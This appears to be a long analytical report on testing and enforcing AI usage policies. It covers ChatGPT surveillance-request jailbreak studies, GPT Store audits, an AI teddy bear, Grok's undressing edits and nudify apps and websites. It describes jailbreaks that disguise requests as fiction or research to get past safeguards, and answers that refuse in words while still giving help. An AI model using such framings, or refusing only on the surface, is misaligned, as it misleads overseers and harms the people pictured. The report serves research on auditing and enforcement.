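| Checks and mistakes cost too much | It handles obvious cases and neglects hard ones | It ignores cases that take a minute to confirm |
| The violator brings revenue | Big customers get more chances than small ones for the same breach | It is just as lenient with free accounts |
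| Another layer should act | It refers complaints elsewhere, but acts when it alone can stop the tool | It acts without waiting, even when others could |
| Knowing is risky | It avoids searching but responds to formal notices; it searches more if the law protects companies that look | It searches widely without such protection |
| The rule is for show | It has no enforcement staff or records, and acts only when embarrassed | It regularly bans paying violators whom nobody has publicized |
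| Restraint is a principle | It states its limits in advance and keeps to them under pressure | It makes exceptions when publicity grows |

The most useful experiment would be to report comparable violations to the same supplier, choosing at random which to report privately and which through the press. If the supplier removed both groups equally fast, it had probably failed to enforce its rule earlier because it lacked information. If it removed only the publicized ones, concern for its reputation would be the better explanation.

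Many nudify tools advertise what they do, so a supplier may have no good excuse for failing to see that they break its rules. It has a better excuse for missing violations that look like ordinary use, such as academic cheating.

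## Tests of AI services and products against the provider's policy

A tester can check some rules by asking a service for something its provider forbids. The tester has to choose a clause, a set of requests and a way to decide whether an answer breaks the clause, and each choice can greatly change the result. For one chatbot store, two teams' results give violation rates of about 0.3% and 59%.

### Asking ChatGPT for help with surveillance

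OpenAI's policy forbids attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without their authorization. It also forbids facial recognition databases built without consent and real-time biometric identification in public spaces. The October 2025 version already contained these clauses, so they applied between March and May 2026, when *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested what help the chatbot would give.

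The study used 110 prompts in seven categories, such as planning camera networks, profiling individuals and spreading disinformation. Half were plain requests and half were jailbreaks, which disguise a request (for example, as fiction or official research) to get past a model's safeguards. Hussain ran each prompt in a fresh session of the public website without logging in, and one person judged whether each answer gave substantive help.

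ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks, or 66.4% of all prompts. Hussain then retried the 22 plain requests that had failed, adding a standard jailbreak phrase, and eight of them succeeded. The model helped least often with disinformation (44.4%) and most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance (91.7%, though there were only 12 of these).

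Hussain drew the categories behind the 66.4% figure from research on AI risks and reports of real surveillance systems, not from OpenAI's clauses, so the figure isn't the share of answers that broke OpenAI's policy. A plan for covertly recording people in their apartments is hard to reconcile with those clauses, but someone with a lawful use could request a large facial recognition system. Hussain also revised the prompts after a pilot and kept the kinds of jailbreak that had worked, so the rate describes this set of prompts and not surveillance requests in general. The plain requests and the jailbreaks covered different scenarios, so the gap between their results can't show how much the jailbreaks helped, although Hussain comes close to reading it that way in the paper's conclusion.

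Some answers contained both a refusal and substantive help. In response to a prompt about suppressing protests, ChatGPT said it couldn't help anyone identify or suppress dissidents, then described how a system for doing this would work. A tester who looked only for refusal wording would have recorded that the safeguards worked.

Hussain counted this pattern only when the answer included code, which happened three times on the first run and once on a retry. Each time, the code did something narrower or safer than the prompt had requested. In one case, ChatGPT declined to identify undocumented immigrants and offered a way to compile anonymous court statistics, which looks more like a good refusal than a disguised violation. Hussain scored only one of the four answers as substantive help, and a standard automated classifier marked all four as harmless. Testers need to judge the refusal and the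 content separately, and a person has to read the doubtful cases.

### Custom chatbots in the GPT Store

In January 2024, OpenAI opened the GPT Store, where users could publish custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up with instructions and sometimes with files or connections to outside services. OpenAI used both software and people to review them before publication. It banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", but *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reports that a search for "girlfriend" brought up several girlfriend chatbots.

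Shen, Shen and colleagues surveyed the store on a much larger scale in *GPTRACKER*. Every two weeks from March to October 2024, they searched it for 10,000 common English words. A language model scored each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions for signs of a banned use. Two of the researchers then checked the 3,166 GPTs that scored above a threshold, and counted a GPT as misused only if both agreed.

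In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested how the chatbots behaved. They searched for GPTs using words related to romance, hacking and schoolwork, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o model write five requests for each one based on its description. They also used GPT-4o to judge the answers against a more detailed version of OpenAI's rules that they had written.

| | Shen and colleagues | Rodriguez and colleagues |
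|---|---|---|
| GPTs examined | 755,297 | 782 |
| How they found them | 10,000 common words | Words such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework" |
| What they judged | The public listing | Answers to five requests |
| What counted as a violation | Both reviewers saw a banned purpose | At least one of the five answers broke a rule |
| GPTs in violation | 2,051 (0.27%) | 459 (58.7%) |
| Removed within about two weeks of a report | 1,316 of 1,804 | Seven |

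Neither percentage is the true prevalence of violations. Shen and colleagues' main count leaves out any GPT whose purpose was hidden. Rodriguez and colleagues searched where they expected violations, and they used a strict standard under which a single rule-breaking answer failed a GPT. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of breaking a rule, 41% of GPTs would fail a five-question test.

The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of subjects. In the tests, 98.0% of the romantic GPTs failed, compared with about two-thirds of the academic ones and 7.4% of the cybersecurity ones. The romantic result is the most persuasive, because many of these GPTs advertised the behaviour the test found. The academic result is weaker. One popular GPT, advertised as a tool for searching and summarizing documents, wrote a complete university essay on request. The researchers counted that as a violation,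 but the essay alone doesn't show that anyone cheated.

Rodriguez and colleagues put 688 of the sets of requests to ordinary ChatGPT to find out where the violations came from. About 93% received the same verdict as before, so the researchers concluded that most violations came from the underlying model. That is a good reason to change the model as well as police the builders, since a builder can't easily make a GPT stricter than the model it runs on. But the comparison doesn't work for rules about what a builder made a chatbot for, such as a ban on GPTs dedicated to romance. Ordinary ChatGPT doesn't break that ban by playing along with one request.

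The researchers also tested how well people agree about violations. Three of them mostly gave the same verdicts on plain requests, but their agreement was close to chance on requests framed as stories or role-play, so they left these indirect requests out of the main study. GPT-4o's verdicts closely matched a human's on plain requests, although that check covered only 40 answers. Half of Hussain's prompts were indirect, and only one person judged the answers, so those scores probably depend more on who judged the answers.

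Two weeks after Shen and colleagues sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 GPTs, 73% of them were gone. When Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence, OpenAI replied five days later and asked them to report each GPT through a public form, which they considered unworkable for so many. One possible reason for the different responses is that OpenAI could confirm most of the first team's cases by reading the GPTs' listings. To accept the second team's cases, it would have had to agree with the team's judgment of a conversation, and its own model would often have handled that conversation in the same way.

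Shen and colleagues found at least five builders who made a new GPT after OpenAI had removed an earlier one. One of them removed the word "JAILBROKEN" from the name and published a replacement within days. The count is a minimum because the researchers matched builders by account and would have missed anyone who returned under a new account.

Cost is not a good reason for a provider to skip a first check. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on writing requests and judging answers for all 782 GPTs. At that rate, checking the 755,297 GPTs in the larger study once would cost less than $10,000, not counting the computing needed to run the chatbots or the staff to review the results. For outsiders, the obstacle is OpenAI's limit on how many messages an account could send. Shen and colleagues estimated that they would need four to six years to send even one prompt to every GPT.

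*Do No Harm?* (2026) later examined a narrower group of 170 medical GPTs that could connect to outside services and found that only 73 had a privacy policy users could open. Seven GPTs linked to an unrelated policy. It is much easier to establish that a policy is missing than that an answer is bad, but checking for a policy doesn't show what happens to a patient's data.

These results describe a product that OpenAI is phasing out. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* states that personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs. OpenAI plans to retire existing GPTs in most of the affected business workspaces on December 11, 2026, and is moving builders to plugins, which bundle instructions, files and connected apps. Future tests of whether OpenAI's review has improved will have to examine plugins.

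### A chatbot inside a teddy bear

OpenAI's consumer terms set a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, but a young child can talk to a toy that runs on an OpenAI model without seeing those terms.

In 2025, the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer group, tested four AI toys, including Kumma, a plush bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Combs (2025) reports that Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexually explicit topics in conversations that lasted more than ten minutes. A test that sends one request per session, as Hussain's did, could miss a failure that appears only after a long conversation.

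After PIRG published its findings that November, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. The toymaker lost access to GPT-4o, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics*. In a statement quoted in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), OpenAI said its policies prohibit any use that would "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18". It said the rules apply to every developer who builds on its models and that it monitors and enforces them.

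The suspension is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to drop a business customer, but much weaker evidence of monitoring, because PIRG had supplied both the proof and the publicity. A better test would be whether OpenAI found similar faults in other toys before anyone complained. OPB notes that several other toys also used OpenAI's technology.

In a follow-up report that December, PIRG acknowledged that FoloToy had carried out an internal safety audit and changed the bear. PIRG still warned that many new AI toys carried risks. The suspension may have pushed FoloToy to make the changes, but a toymaker that loses access to one provider's model can also switch to another's.

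A children's toy is easier to judge against a usage policy than a general chatbot because the tester knows the intended users are children. OpenAI's current policy bans exposing minors to sexual content. A tester would have to establish a ChatGPT user's age before applying that clause, but a sexual conversation with a children's teddy bear is a clear breach.

### Grok's image editing on X

The Grok episode involved a provider's own chatbot on its own social network. Users of X could reply to someone's photo and ask xAI's Grok to edit it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Around the end of 2025, large numbers of people used this feature to make women in photos appear undressed or in revealing clothes.

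xAI's acceptable-use policy banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualization of children. X's rules banned intimate images shared without consent, including digitally altered ones. Those rules clearly covered a realistic nude made from a stranger's photo. They were less clear about a bikini, which many users requested, although the woman in the photo may have found the picture just as humiliating.

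Researchers could estimate the number of images because Grok posted them publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample and estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days. The two estimates use different definitions. The campaign group counted people in swimwear and did not examine the prompts, so its total includes some images that Grok invented from text alone. Neither estimate counts policy violations, but if even a small fraction of these images broke the policy, enforcement failed seriously.

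X responded in two steps. On January 9, 2026, it limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. Subscribers, who were easier to identify, could still make the images. A tester with a free account would have been refused that day and might have concluded that X was now enforcing its rule. On January 14, X said it had blocked Grok's account from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. That restriction addressed the conduct itself and settled the question about bikinis.

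Researchers can also study what people ask for. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) analyzed requests for sexualized deepfakes across the wider internet and found that a common motive was to publicly humiliate the person pictured.

To measure how well the block worked, researchers would need to match each request with Grok's reply and calculate the share of requests that produced a banned image before and after January 14. Counting requests alone would not show how many images Grok made, because it may refuse, not reply or produce something milder, and one person may repeat a request after failed attempts. Public posts also leave out private requests in the Grok app.

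Even a complete block on X would not cover other routes to the model. In a test by the Tech Transparency Project, another company's app, Uncensored AI, used xAI's technology to undress a woman in a photo, while xAI's own app refused.

### What happens outside the test

Tests with invented requests show what a service can do, but not how often people use it that way. Rodriguez and colleagues gave every GPT equal weight, although most had fewer than 1,000 chats and a few had more than 100,000. A violation in a popular GPT could matter more than violations in hundreds that nobody opened. Their tests also consisted of single questions, while a real user may rephrase a refused request or approach it gradually. The researchers therefore describe their violation rate as a lower bound, but that is true only of what the GPTs could be made to do, since many users may never ask for anything forbidden.

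Results also go out of date. ChatGPT's public website did not show Hussain which version of the model was answering, so other researchers can't repeat the test on the same version. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so they can't exactly repeat the comparison with ordinary ChatGPT either. If a new test gives a better result, the provider may have tightened its safeguards or changed the model for other reasons. Testers can reduce this problem by running the same requests on a schedule and keeping some of them secret, so that the provider can't fix only the published examples.

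A provider's actions after the model replies are the hardest to observe. A model may answer a forbidden request while another system flags the account for review. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring protests. Hussain's tests used no login, so there was no account to ban. This was a sensible way to measure what anyone can get for free, but it left out enforcement that follows a user over time.

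A tester could send forbidden requests from several accounts and record which accounts the provider warned or banned. But OpenAI's policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" as well as circumventing its safeguards, so the tester could lose the accounts for running the test. Such a ban would enforce the policy, but the tester might not know which rule had triggered it. Providers could solve this by registering outside testers and telling them afterwards which accounts monitoring had flagged and why.

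## Audits of app stores

Outsiders can check an app store's enforcement more directly than a chatbot provider's monitoring, because an app's listing disappears when the store removes it. Choosing which apps to test is difficult. In 2026, some auditors searched for words that describe the banned use, while others searched for a harmless feature and tested whether people could misuse it.

### Searching for apps that undress people

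For *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, the Tech Transparency Project searched both stores in January 2026 for terms such as "nudify" and "undress". It tested dozens of the top results, along with dozens of apps from a list that CNBC had shared. The testers used AI-generated photos of clothed women who do not exist. They asked image and video generators to undress the women, and face-swap apps to put their faces on nude bodies.

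The group found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could show a woman naked, partly naked, or in a bikini or similar clothing. Both stores carried 38 of them, so there were 64 different apps. The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that the apps had more than 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million.

The testers used only free features. Some apps had none, so the testers relied on the templates shown on those apps' home screens and did not test the apps themselves. Free tests can also miss apps that make nude images only for subscribers.

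The same app could behave differently in the two stores. On Android, WonderSnap made a video of a woman taking off her sweater and baring her chest. The iPhone version blocked a request to remove her top but allowed one to show her dancing in a bikini. AI Dress Up, a clothes-fitting app with an all-ages rating on Google Play, blurred the nude image it had made and displayed the warning "+18 content detected", but then let the tester tap to see the image. The app could evidently detect nudity, but its developer had not set it to block such images.

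The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published in April, reports a more systematic test. Using new accounts, the testers entered seven search terms, including "deepnude", "face swap" and "AI NSFW" (not safe for work), and tried the top ten results for each. They found that 20 of the 49 apps on Google Play and 18 of the 46 in Apple's store could depict a woman as nude or scantily clad.

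This time the group also recorded what the stores promoted. In three of the Apple searches, the top result was an ad for an app that could undress people. On Google Play, searches for "adult AI" and "AI NSFW" brought up sponsored apps, including Magic AI. That app opened on a gallery of nude AI-generated women, and one of its paid templates, "AI remove clothes", came with instructions to upload a photo of a real person. When a tester typed "AI NS", Apple's autocomplete suggested "image to video ai nsfw". Apple's suggestions led to nine apps that could undress people, and Google's led to two.

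Autocomplete suggestions may only reflect what other people type, so they aren't evidence that anyone at Apple or Google chose to promote these apps. The ads are harder to excuse, because a store knows which ads it sells on the search term "deepfake" even if it doesn't know what an app does with a photo. Apple says it prohibits ads that promote "adult-oriented themes". Google had plenty of warning, since 404 Media reported in 2024 that searches for phrases like "undress apps" produced promoted results.

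### Testing apps that look harmless

*Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) examines dual-use apps, which developers sell for a harmless purpose but which can also do something the policy forbids. The researchers, from Cornell and Georgetown, searched both stores for "face swap", ignored the ads, and collected 210 apps from each store.

They could test only 155 of these. Of the other 265, 82 had no face-swap feature and 83 had one that did not fit the test, most often because users could put a face only into the developer's own pictures. Another 43 had disappeared from the stores, 38 had technical faults such as crashing, and the remaining 19 were mostly not in English or too old for the test devices.

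Each test needed a picture of a clothed person's face and a picture of a nude body. The researchers prepared four AI-generated pairs, one each for a light-skinned man, a light-skinned woman, a dark-skinned man and a dark-skinned woman. They tried all four pairs in each app and paid for access when required, as about half the apps did. If an app returned a vague error, they repeated the swap with two clothed pictures. If that worked, they counted the app as having blocked the nudity; otherwise, they excluded it as broken.

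| Result | Apple | Google Play | Both stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four nude swaps | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Allowed some of them | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Refused all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |
| Apps tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

Of the 16 apps that allowed some nude swaps across the four pairs, 12 would have passed a test that used only the light-skinned woman. Eight failed only on one of the dark-skinned people, and three failed only on one of the light-skinned people. An auditor who used a single test photo could therefore pass an app whose filter protects only some people.

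The 70% figure covers only the face-swap apps that the researchers could test. But even if every untested app were harmless, 109 of the 420 search results, or 26%, would have allowed nude swaps without restriction. Zeng told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that the scale was "pretty surprising".

Google's lower rate may result from its rules. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to prevent users from making restricted content, and the researchers found no such requirement in Apple's guidelines at the time. The difference between the stores is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012), although a single search term may have returned a different mix of apps in each store.

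These rules also affect what the percentages mean. On Google Play, an AI face-swap app without a nudity filter appears to break the store's policy, so the 59% is evidence of an enforcement gap. Daffalla and colleagues read Apple's guidelines as banning apps that contain objectionable material but not harmless-looking apps that customers can use to make it. If they are right, much of the 80% in Apple's store reflects a gap in the policy. The Tech Transparency Project reads the same guidelines more broadly and treats an app that makes nude images on request as an apparent violation.

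### Why reading the listing isn't enough

None of the 155 apps in the face-swap study was advertised as a nudify tool. Their listings advertised jokes, memes and movie scenes. Of the 155, 63 suggested swapping faces with celebrities and 45 with friends or family. There was no significant link between an app's advertised purpose and whether it blocked nudity, and popularity did not predict blocking either.

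The apps' legal documents were just as uninformative. The researchers found terms of service for 106 of the apps. Only 17 specifically banned harmful uses of their AI features, 38 required the consent of the people in the photos, and 52 banned sexually explicit content. The ban on explicit content was about as common among apps that allowed all four nude swaps (33%) as among apps that refused them all (37%).

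According to their privacy policies, 81 apps processed faces on remote servers and only 17 did so on the user's phone. The developer or its supplier runs those servers, so either company could add a filter that checks the pictures for nudity.

Some developers deliberately keep sexual content out of their store listings. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores could be used* reports that many makers of face-swap apps advertise on porn sites and social media while writing tame descriptions for the stores. Indicator also found a face-swap app that Google Play rated "E", for everyone, while its ads on Meta's platforms showed an actress's face inserted into a sex scene. 404 Media's *Apple’s Huge “Dual Use” Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* describes a Reddit ad for a face-swap app that offered to use videos "even from your favorite website", next to an imitation of Pornhub's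 logo.

Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Context that Apple would have to check what an app can do, not rely on "a superficial reading of the description". Daffalla and colleagues recommend that stores regularly test a sample of AI image apps. Stores could also check how developers advertise elsewhere. 林 reports that when AI Forensics did this for the network that WIRED exposed in November, it found more than 84,000 matching ads in Meta's public ad library from January 2026 onwards.

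Companion apps, which let users create an artificial friend or partner, raise the same problem. Researchers at the University of Washington and Georgetown examined 30 of the almost 500 such apps in the stores. According to Indicator, 14 let users upload a real person's picture to represent the companion or shape its appearance, and nine could generate explicit images. These figures do not show how many apps did both. The researchers also found almost 150 ads on Meta's platforms for companions that looked like "someone you know" or "someone you shouldn't". Grace Brigham, a co-author, said the apps seemed to rely mainly on complaints from the people affected. Those people may never learn that a stranger has used their photo for a private chatbot, and so may not know to complain.

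### From audit to removal

The stores' removals in 2026 usually followed outside pressure, mostly from reporters but also from campaigners and a city government. In May, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition of 55 organizations in asking state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google. Their letter accused the two stores of "driving and profiting from the deepfake abuse epidemic". *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that the city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in July. *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) describes the removals that followed.

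The Tech Transparency Project published its third audit, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), in October. The group set up four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls, and tested the first 15 results for each of 14 search terms. The accounts could access 135 nudify apps in total.

| Month | What outsiders did | What the stores did |
|---|---|---|
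| January | Tech Transparency Project gave the stores its list of apps, and CNBC asked about them | Apple said it had removed 28 apps (the group counted 27) and warned other developers; Google removed 31 |
| April | Tech Transparency Project and Bloomberg shared new findings | Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven |
| July | San Francisco sent its letters | Apple removed several apps, according to Pal |
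| October | Tech Transparency Project asked for comment on its third audit | Apple announced stricter guidelines three days later; Google suspended apps and restricted search terms |
| November | WIRED gave Apple the web domains of a network of disguised apps | Apple removed 19 apps; 林 reports that Google had already removed most of its copies |

The stores acted quickly once they had a list of apps. In January, Google told CNBC that it had suspended several apps, and within hours it had removed 31. This speed is consistent with the stores having lacked information, but they could have found many of the same apps by searching their own stores for "undress". Google's removals before WIRED contacted it are better evidence that its detection works, because those apps hid their explicit features from ordinary users.

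It is harder to tell whether removed apps came back. The April searches returned DreamFace, RemakeFace and Reface again, and Google was running an ad for Collart, another app from the January audit. The group does not say whether these apps had left the store in between. When it retested DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart, all three no longer made nude images but still made bikini images. They may have stayed in the store with changed settings, which would be a partial success for enforcement rather than a reappearance.

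An auditor who searches for an app only by name might mistake a renaming for a removal. Uncensored AI, the app that used Grok to undress a woman in a test, was later renamed Chat AI – Simple AI. A developer can also replace an app with a new one. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that the investigators traced November's network to Chinese developers and one Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology. If a store removes such a network's apps one at a time, the network is likely to return.

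The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found signs of progress between the April and October audits. In March, it searched both stores using common terms for nudify tools and found numerous apps. In June, it found none using the same terms. The institute concluded that both stores had acted against apps that openly advertised themselves as nudify tools.

A store can clear the search results for a term by removing the apps or by blocking the term. By October, both stores were blocking "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". Using teenage accounts, the Tech Transparency Project found its 135 apps with terms that still worked, including "AI try on", "AI kiss" and "face swap". The institute did not run any of the tools, so it could not tell what an ordinary-looking photo editor would do. It warned that keyword checks would miss such apps.

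The October total does not show that the problem had grown since January. The group used more search terms and tested more results for each, so it would probably have found more apps even if the stores had not changed.

### What the stores earn from these apps

The Tech Transparency Project suggests that Apple and Google may have been less vigilant because they profit from nudify apps. The stores take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so the two companies together received at most about $35 million of the $117 million that the January apps had earned over their lifetimes. Each company takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

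Many of the apps were general photo or video editors, so some of the $35 million came from permitted uses. The group gives revenue figures for five apps, including DreamFace and Collart, that produced nude or topless images in its tests. Together they had earned only about $3.3 million.

Estimated earnings from the unsafe face-swap apps are also small. Indicator estimated that the ten highest earners still in Apple's store in late May had netted more than $186,000 in the previous month. At a 30% commission, Apple's share would be about $56,000 if that was what customers paid, or about $80,000 if it was what developers kept after the commission.

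The October audit produced a much larger figure. Its 135 apps had made $3.9 billion, 30% of which is $1.17 billion. But the search terms included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which probably brought up popular apps that people mostly use for other things. The $1.17 billion is a better guide to what the stores could lose if they banned whole categories of apps, as 404 Media suggests Apple might do with face-swapping.

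A rule requiring nudity filters would put much less money at risk. Daffalla and colleagues found no sign that apps with filters were less popular, and checking for a filter is cheap. At the average prices they report, access to all the paid apps in their study cost less than $1,000, although the stores would also have to pay testers.

Commission is therefore a weak explanation for leaving a known nudify app in the store, though it better explains reluctance to restrict AI image apps as a group. These sums exclude the stores' advertising revenue, for which the Tech Transparency Project gives no figure.

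### Disputes over the counts

The app maker Kindroid objected that swimwear isn't sexual. This matters for the Tech Transparency Project's counts, because neither the January nor the April total separates apps that make only bikini images from apps that produce nudity. Google's rules partly support the group, because they prohibit "sexually suggestive poses" by people who are "minimally clothed", but a picture of someone standing in a bikini isn't necessarily suggestive. The face-swap study largely avoids this dispute because all its target bodies were nude, although it counted one app that blurred the genitals in its output.

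Searches for words like "deepnude" also can't measure prevalence. The face-swap study avoids part of this problem because it used an innocent search term and still found that most of the apps it could test had no safeguards. Download totals can't measure prevalence either, because they include people who installed an app for harmless uses such as making cartoon portraits. Apple and Google could measure it by testing a random sample from their full lists of image apps.

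Several developers said they had not known what their apps could do. The developer of AI Dress Up acknowledged the fault and released an updated Android version the same day. Swapify made a preview of a woman taking her top off, which its developer called a "potential edge case or enforcement gap". Such replies are believable from small companies that build on someone else's model, but not from the maker of an app with a button for removing clothes.

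Apple blames "bait-and-switch" changes that developers make after review. That explanation fits the November network but not the face-swap apps, which made the nude images with their advertised feature. Apple's October guidelines now explicitly prohibit apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery". A reviewer will have to test a face-swap app with a nude picture to apply that rule.

Google's spokesman said in April that the company investigates when people report violations. At least one investigation may have cleared an app too easily. A lawyer for Reface, which has more than 100 million installs on Google Play, said Google had looked into the app after the January audit and found it "in full compliance". The lawyer added that its bikini templates contained no nudity. When Daffalla and colleagues tested Reface with their own pictures, both the Apple and Google versions put the dark-skinned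 man's face on a nude body.

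## Which web hosts, sign-in services and model-sharing sites serve banned uses

A nudify tool that runs as a website doesn't need an app store's approval, but it still depends on other companies. The operator registers a domain name, rents servers and often puts a content delivery network such as Cloudflare in front of them. Customers may see an advertisement on Facebook and then log in with a Google account. Many of these arrangements are publicly visible, so researchers can identify a site's suppliers without its cooperation.

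### Tracing a site's suppliers

When someone opens a website, their browser looks up the site's numerical address and contacts the machine there. The browser checks the machine's certificate, a digital document that confirms the site's identity and allows an encrypted connection, and then downloads the page's code. Researchers record the address, certificate and code, along with the domain's public registration record (WHOIS).

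| Trace | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registration record | The registrar and the registration date | The owner, if a privacy service hides the name |
| Numerical address | The company whose machine answers visitors | Whether that machine stores the site or only shields the one that does |
| Headers in the server's reply | The software or delivery network that handled the request | Where the original files are |
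| Certificate | The authority that issued it | Whether the site's operator ever dealt with that authority |
| Page code | Scripts, login buttons and payment logos from other companies | Whether those services actually work on the site |
| Site icon, contact address, terms of service | Possible links to other sites | Who ultimately runs them |

A host stores a site's files and runs its software. If the host closes the account, the site goes down until the operator rebuilds it elsewhere. A delivery network keeps copies of pages close to visitors and absorbs the junk traffic that attackers use to knock sites offline. If it drops a customer, the original server keeps running, but the site may load more slowly and attackers can reach the server directly.

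According to ADL, Cloudflare describes itself as a neutral "pass-through" service that does not often "definitively store" content. But it also sells hosting, and a site that uses either service can show a Cloudflare address. A count of hosts based on addresses alone may therefore list Cloudflare as the host of sites it only shields.

Certificates can mislead in a similar way. Cloudflare obtains them automatically for its customers, and Google is one of the authorities that issue them, so Google may have issued a nudify site's certificate without dealing with its operator. A working Google login is better evidence of a direct relationship, because a developer has to register with Google to offer it, and Google can withdraw that registration.

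### Two surveys of nudify sites

In July 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis published a study of 85 nudify sites for Indicator. They reviewed the sites by hand, inspected their code and collected data from other services. The sites had about 18.5 million visitors a month in total. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them, and 53 offered Google sign-in. The count of 62 combines hosting with content delivery, so it doesn't show how many sites Amazon or Cloudflare could have taken offline on their own.

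The Institute for Strategic Dialogue surveyed 181 sites in March 2026. It found them through search engines and links in social media posts, ran an automated scan of their suppliers, and examined 28 of the busier sites by hand. The last column of the table below gives the likely effect of losing each service.

| Supplier and service | Sites | If the supplier withdrew it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare: delivery and protection from attacks | 104 (about 58%) | The site might slow down or fall to an attack |
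| Vercel: delivery and hosting of the pages visitors see | 28 (16%) | Those pages would go down until the operator moved them |
| Namecheap: domain registration | 65 (36%) | The address could stop working |
| Google Tag Manager: managing tracking and advertising scripts | 93 (51%) | The operator would lose data, but visitors might notice nothing |
| Google Trust Services: certificates | 58% | The operator could get a free certificate elsewhere |

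Many of these sites use Google's services, but they could easily do without the two in the table. The earlier study's finding on sign-in matters more, because if Google withdrew that service, a customer who had always logged in through it could lose access to credits they had bought, at least until the site offered another way to log in.

As in its app store searches, the institute did not run the tools, because doing so could have paid the operators or helped train their models. It therefore relied partly on operators' claims. The sample includes face-swap sites and general image editors that appeared to lack safeguards, so a supplier would need to test a site before dropping it for breaking a rule. The sample also favours sites that are easy to find through searches and public links.

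Some businesses run more than one of the sites. Privacy services hid the owners of 144 of the 181 domains (80%), but this is common for ordinary websites too and isn't evidence of wrongdoing. The researchers instead looked for shared operators by comparing the small icons that browsers display beside a site's name. Matching icon files alone pointed to at least 12 groups of sites with a common operator.

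Nine domains shared both an icon and an IP address, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Another ten shared a Vercel IP address, which is weaker evidence of a link because Vercel serves many unrelated customers from the same addresses. The institute also found that one site's pricing page sent customers to a second site, which is good evidence of a business connection.

The corporate records were also hard to follow. One of the busiest sites had registrations in Belize and England, including one at a home in Norwich, and its terms specified Estonian law. One company collected customers' money and another provided the service, so a supplier that bans one may still be serving the other.

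### What the suppliers knew

The institute says there is no suggestion that the infrastructure companies knew nudify sites were using their services. That is a fair reading of its evidence, since public records can't show what a company's staff knew, but the companies may still have had reason to check.

Indicator had already named several of them in July 2025. Later that year, it looked at ten of the most popular nudify sites and found that five used Cloudflare and six accepted Google logins. Those ten sites received more than 10 million visits in October, 4% more than six months earlier. Whatever the suppliers did after the first study, they had not cleared the best-known sites from their services, and they can less easily claim not to have known about these than about obscure ones.

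*The Backbone of Abuse*, a separate study by researchers at Lancaster University and Dartmouth College, examined sites that publish AI-generated intimate images without consent, rather than the tools that make them. The researchers started with 400 web addresses and found 88 sites hosting such images. Only 38 of these were dedicated to this material, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). The other 50 carried other content too, so a supplier that cut off a whole site could also remove a lot of lawful material.

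A study of internet services used for deepfake abuse identified five dominant suppliers: Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton (Cole, 2026, *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*). All five forbid illegal uses of their services. Cloudflare, Namecheap and Proton did not answer 404 Media's questions about the findings.

Google replied that it could not investigate "without the specific domains from the report". A company does need to identify an account before closing it, but Google also said that it lowers the search ranking of sites from which it has removed many explicit images. It could use those removal records to identify likely offenders and check whether they use its advertising or login services.

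WordPress said that it is "open-source software, not a hosting provider" and has no control over sites that others host. That answer holds for a site whose owner downloads WordPress and runs it on a rented server. But Hany Farid, one of the researchers, pointed out that WordPress.com does host websites. To know whether the answer applies, an auditor has to find out whether WordPress.com hosts the site.

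### Whether sites simply move

About three-quarters of the sites in the institute's survey depended on Cloudflare or Vercel, so a few companies could disrupt many sites at once. But the institute warns that operators can quickly move to other providers. Many already run several sites, so they can send customers to another when one goes down. The institute concludes that lasting enforcement would probably require suppliers to coordinate.

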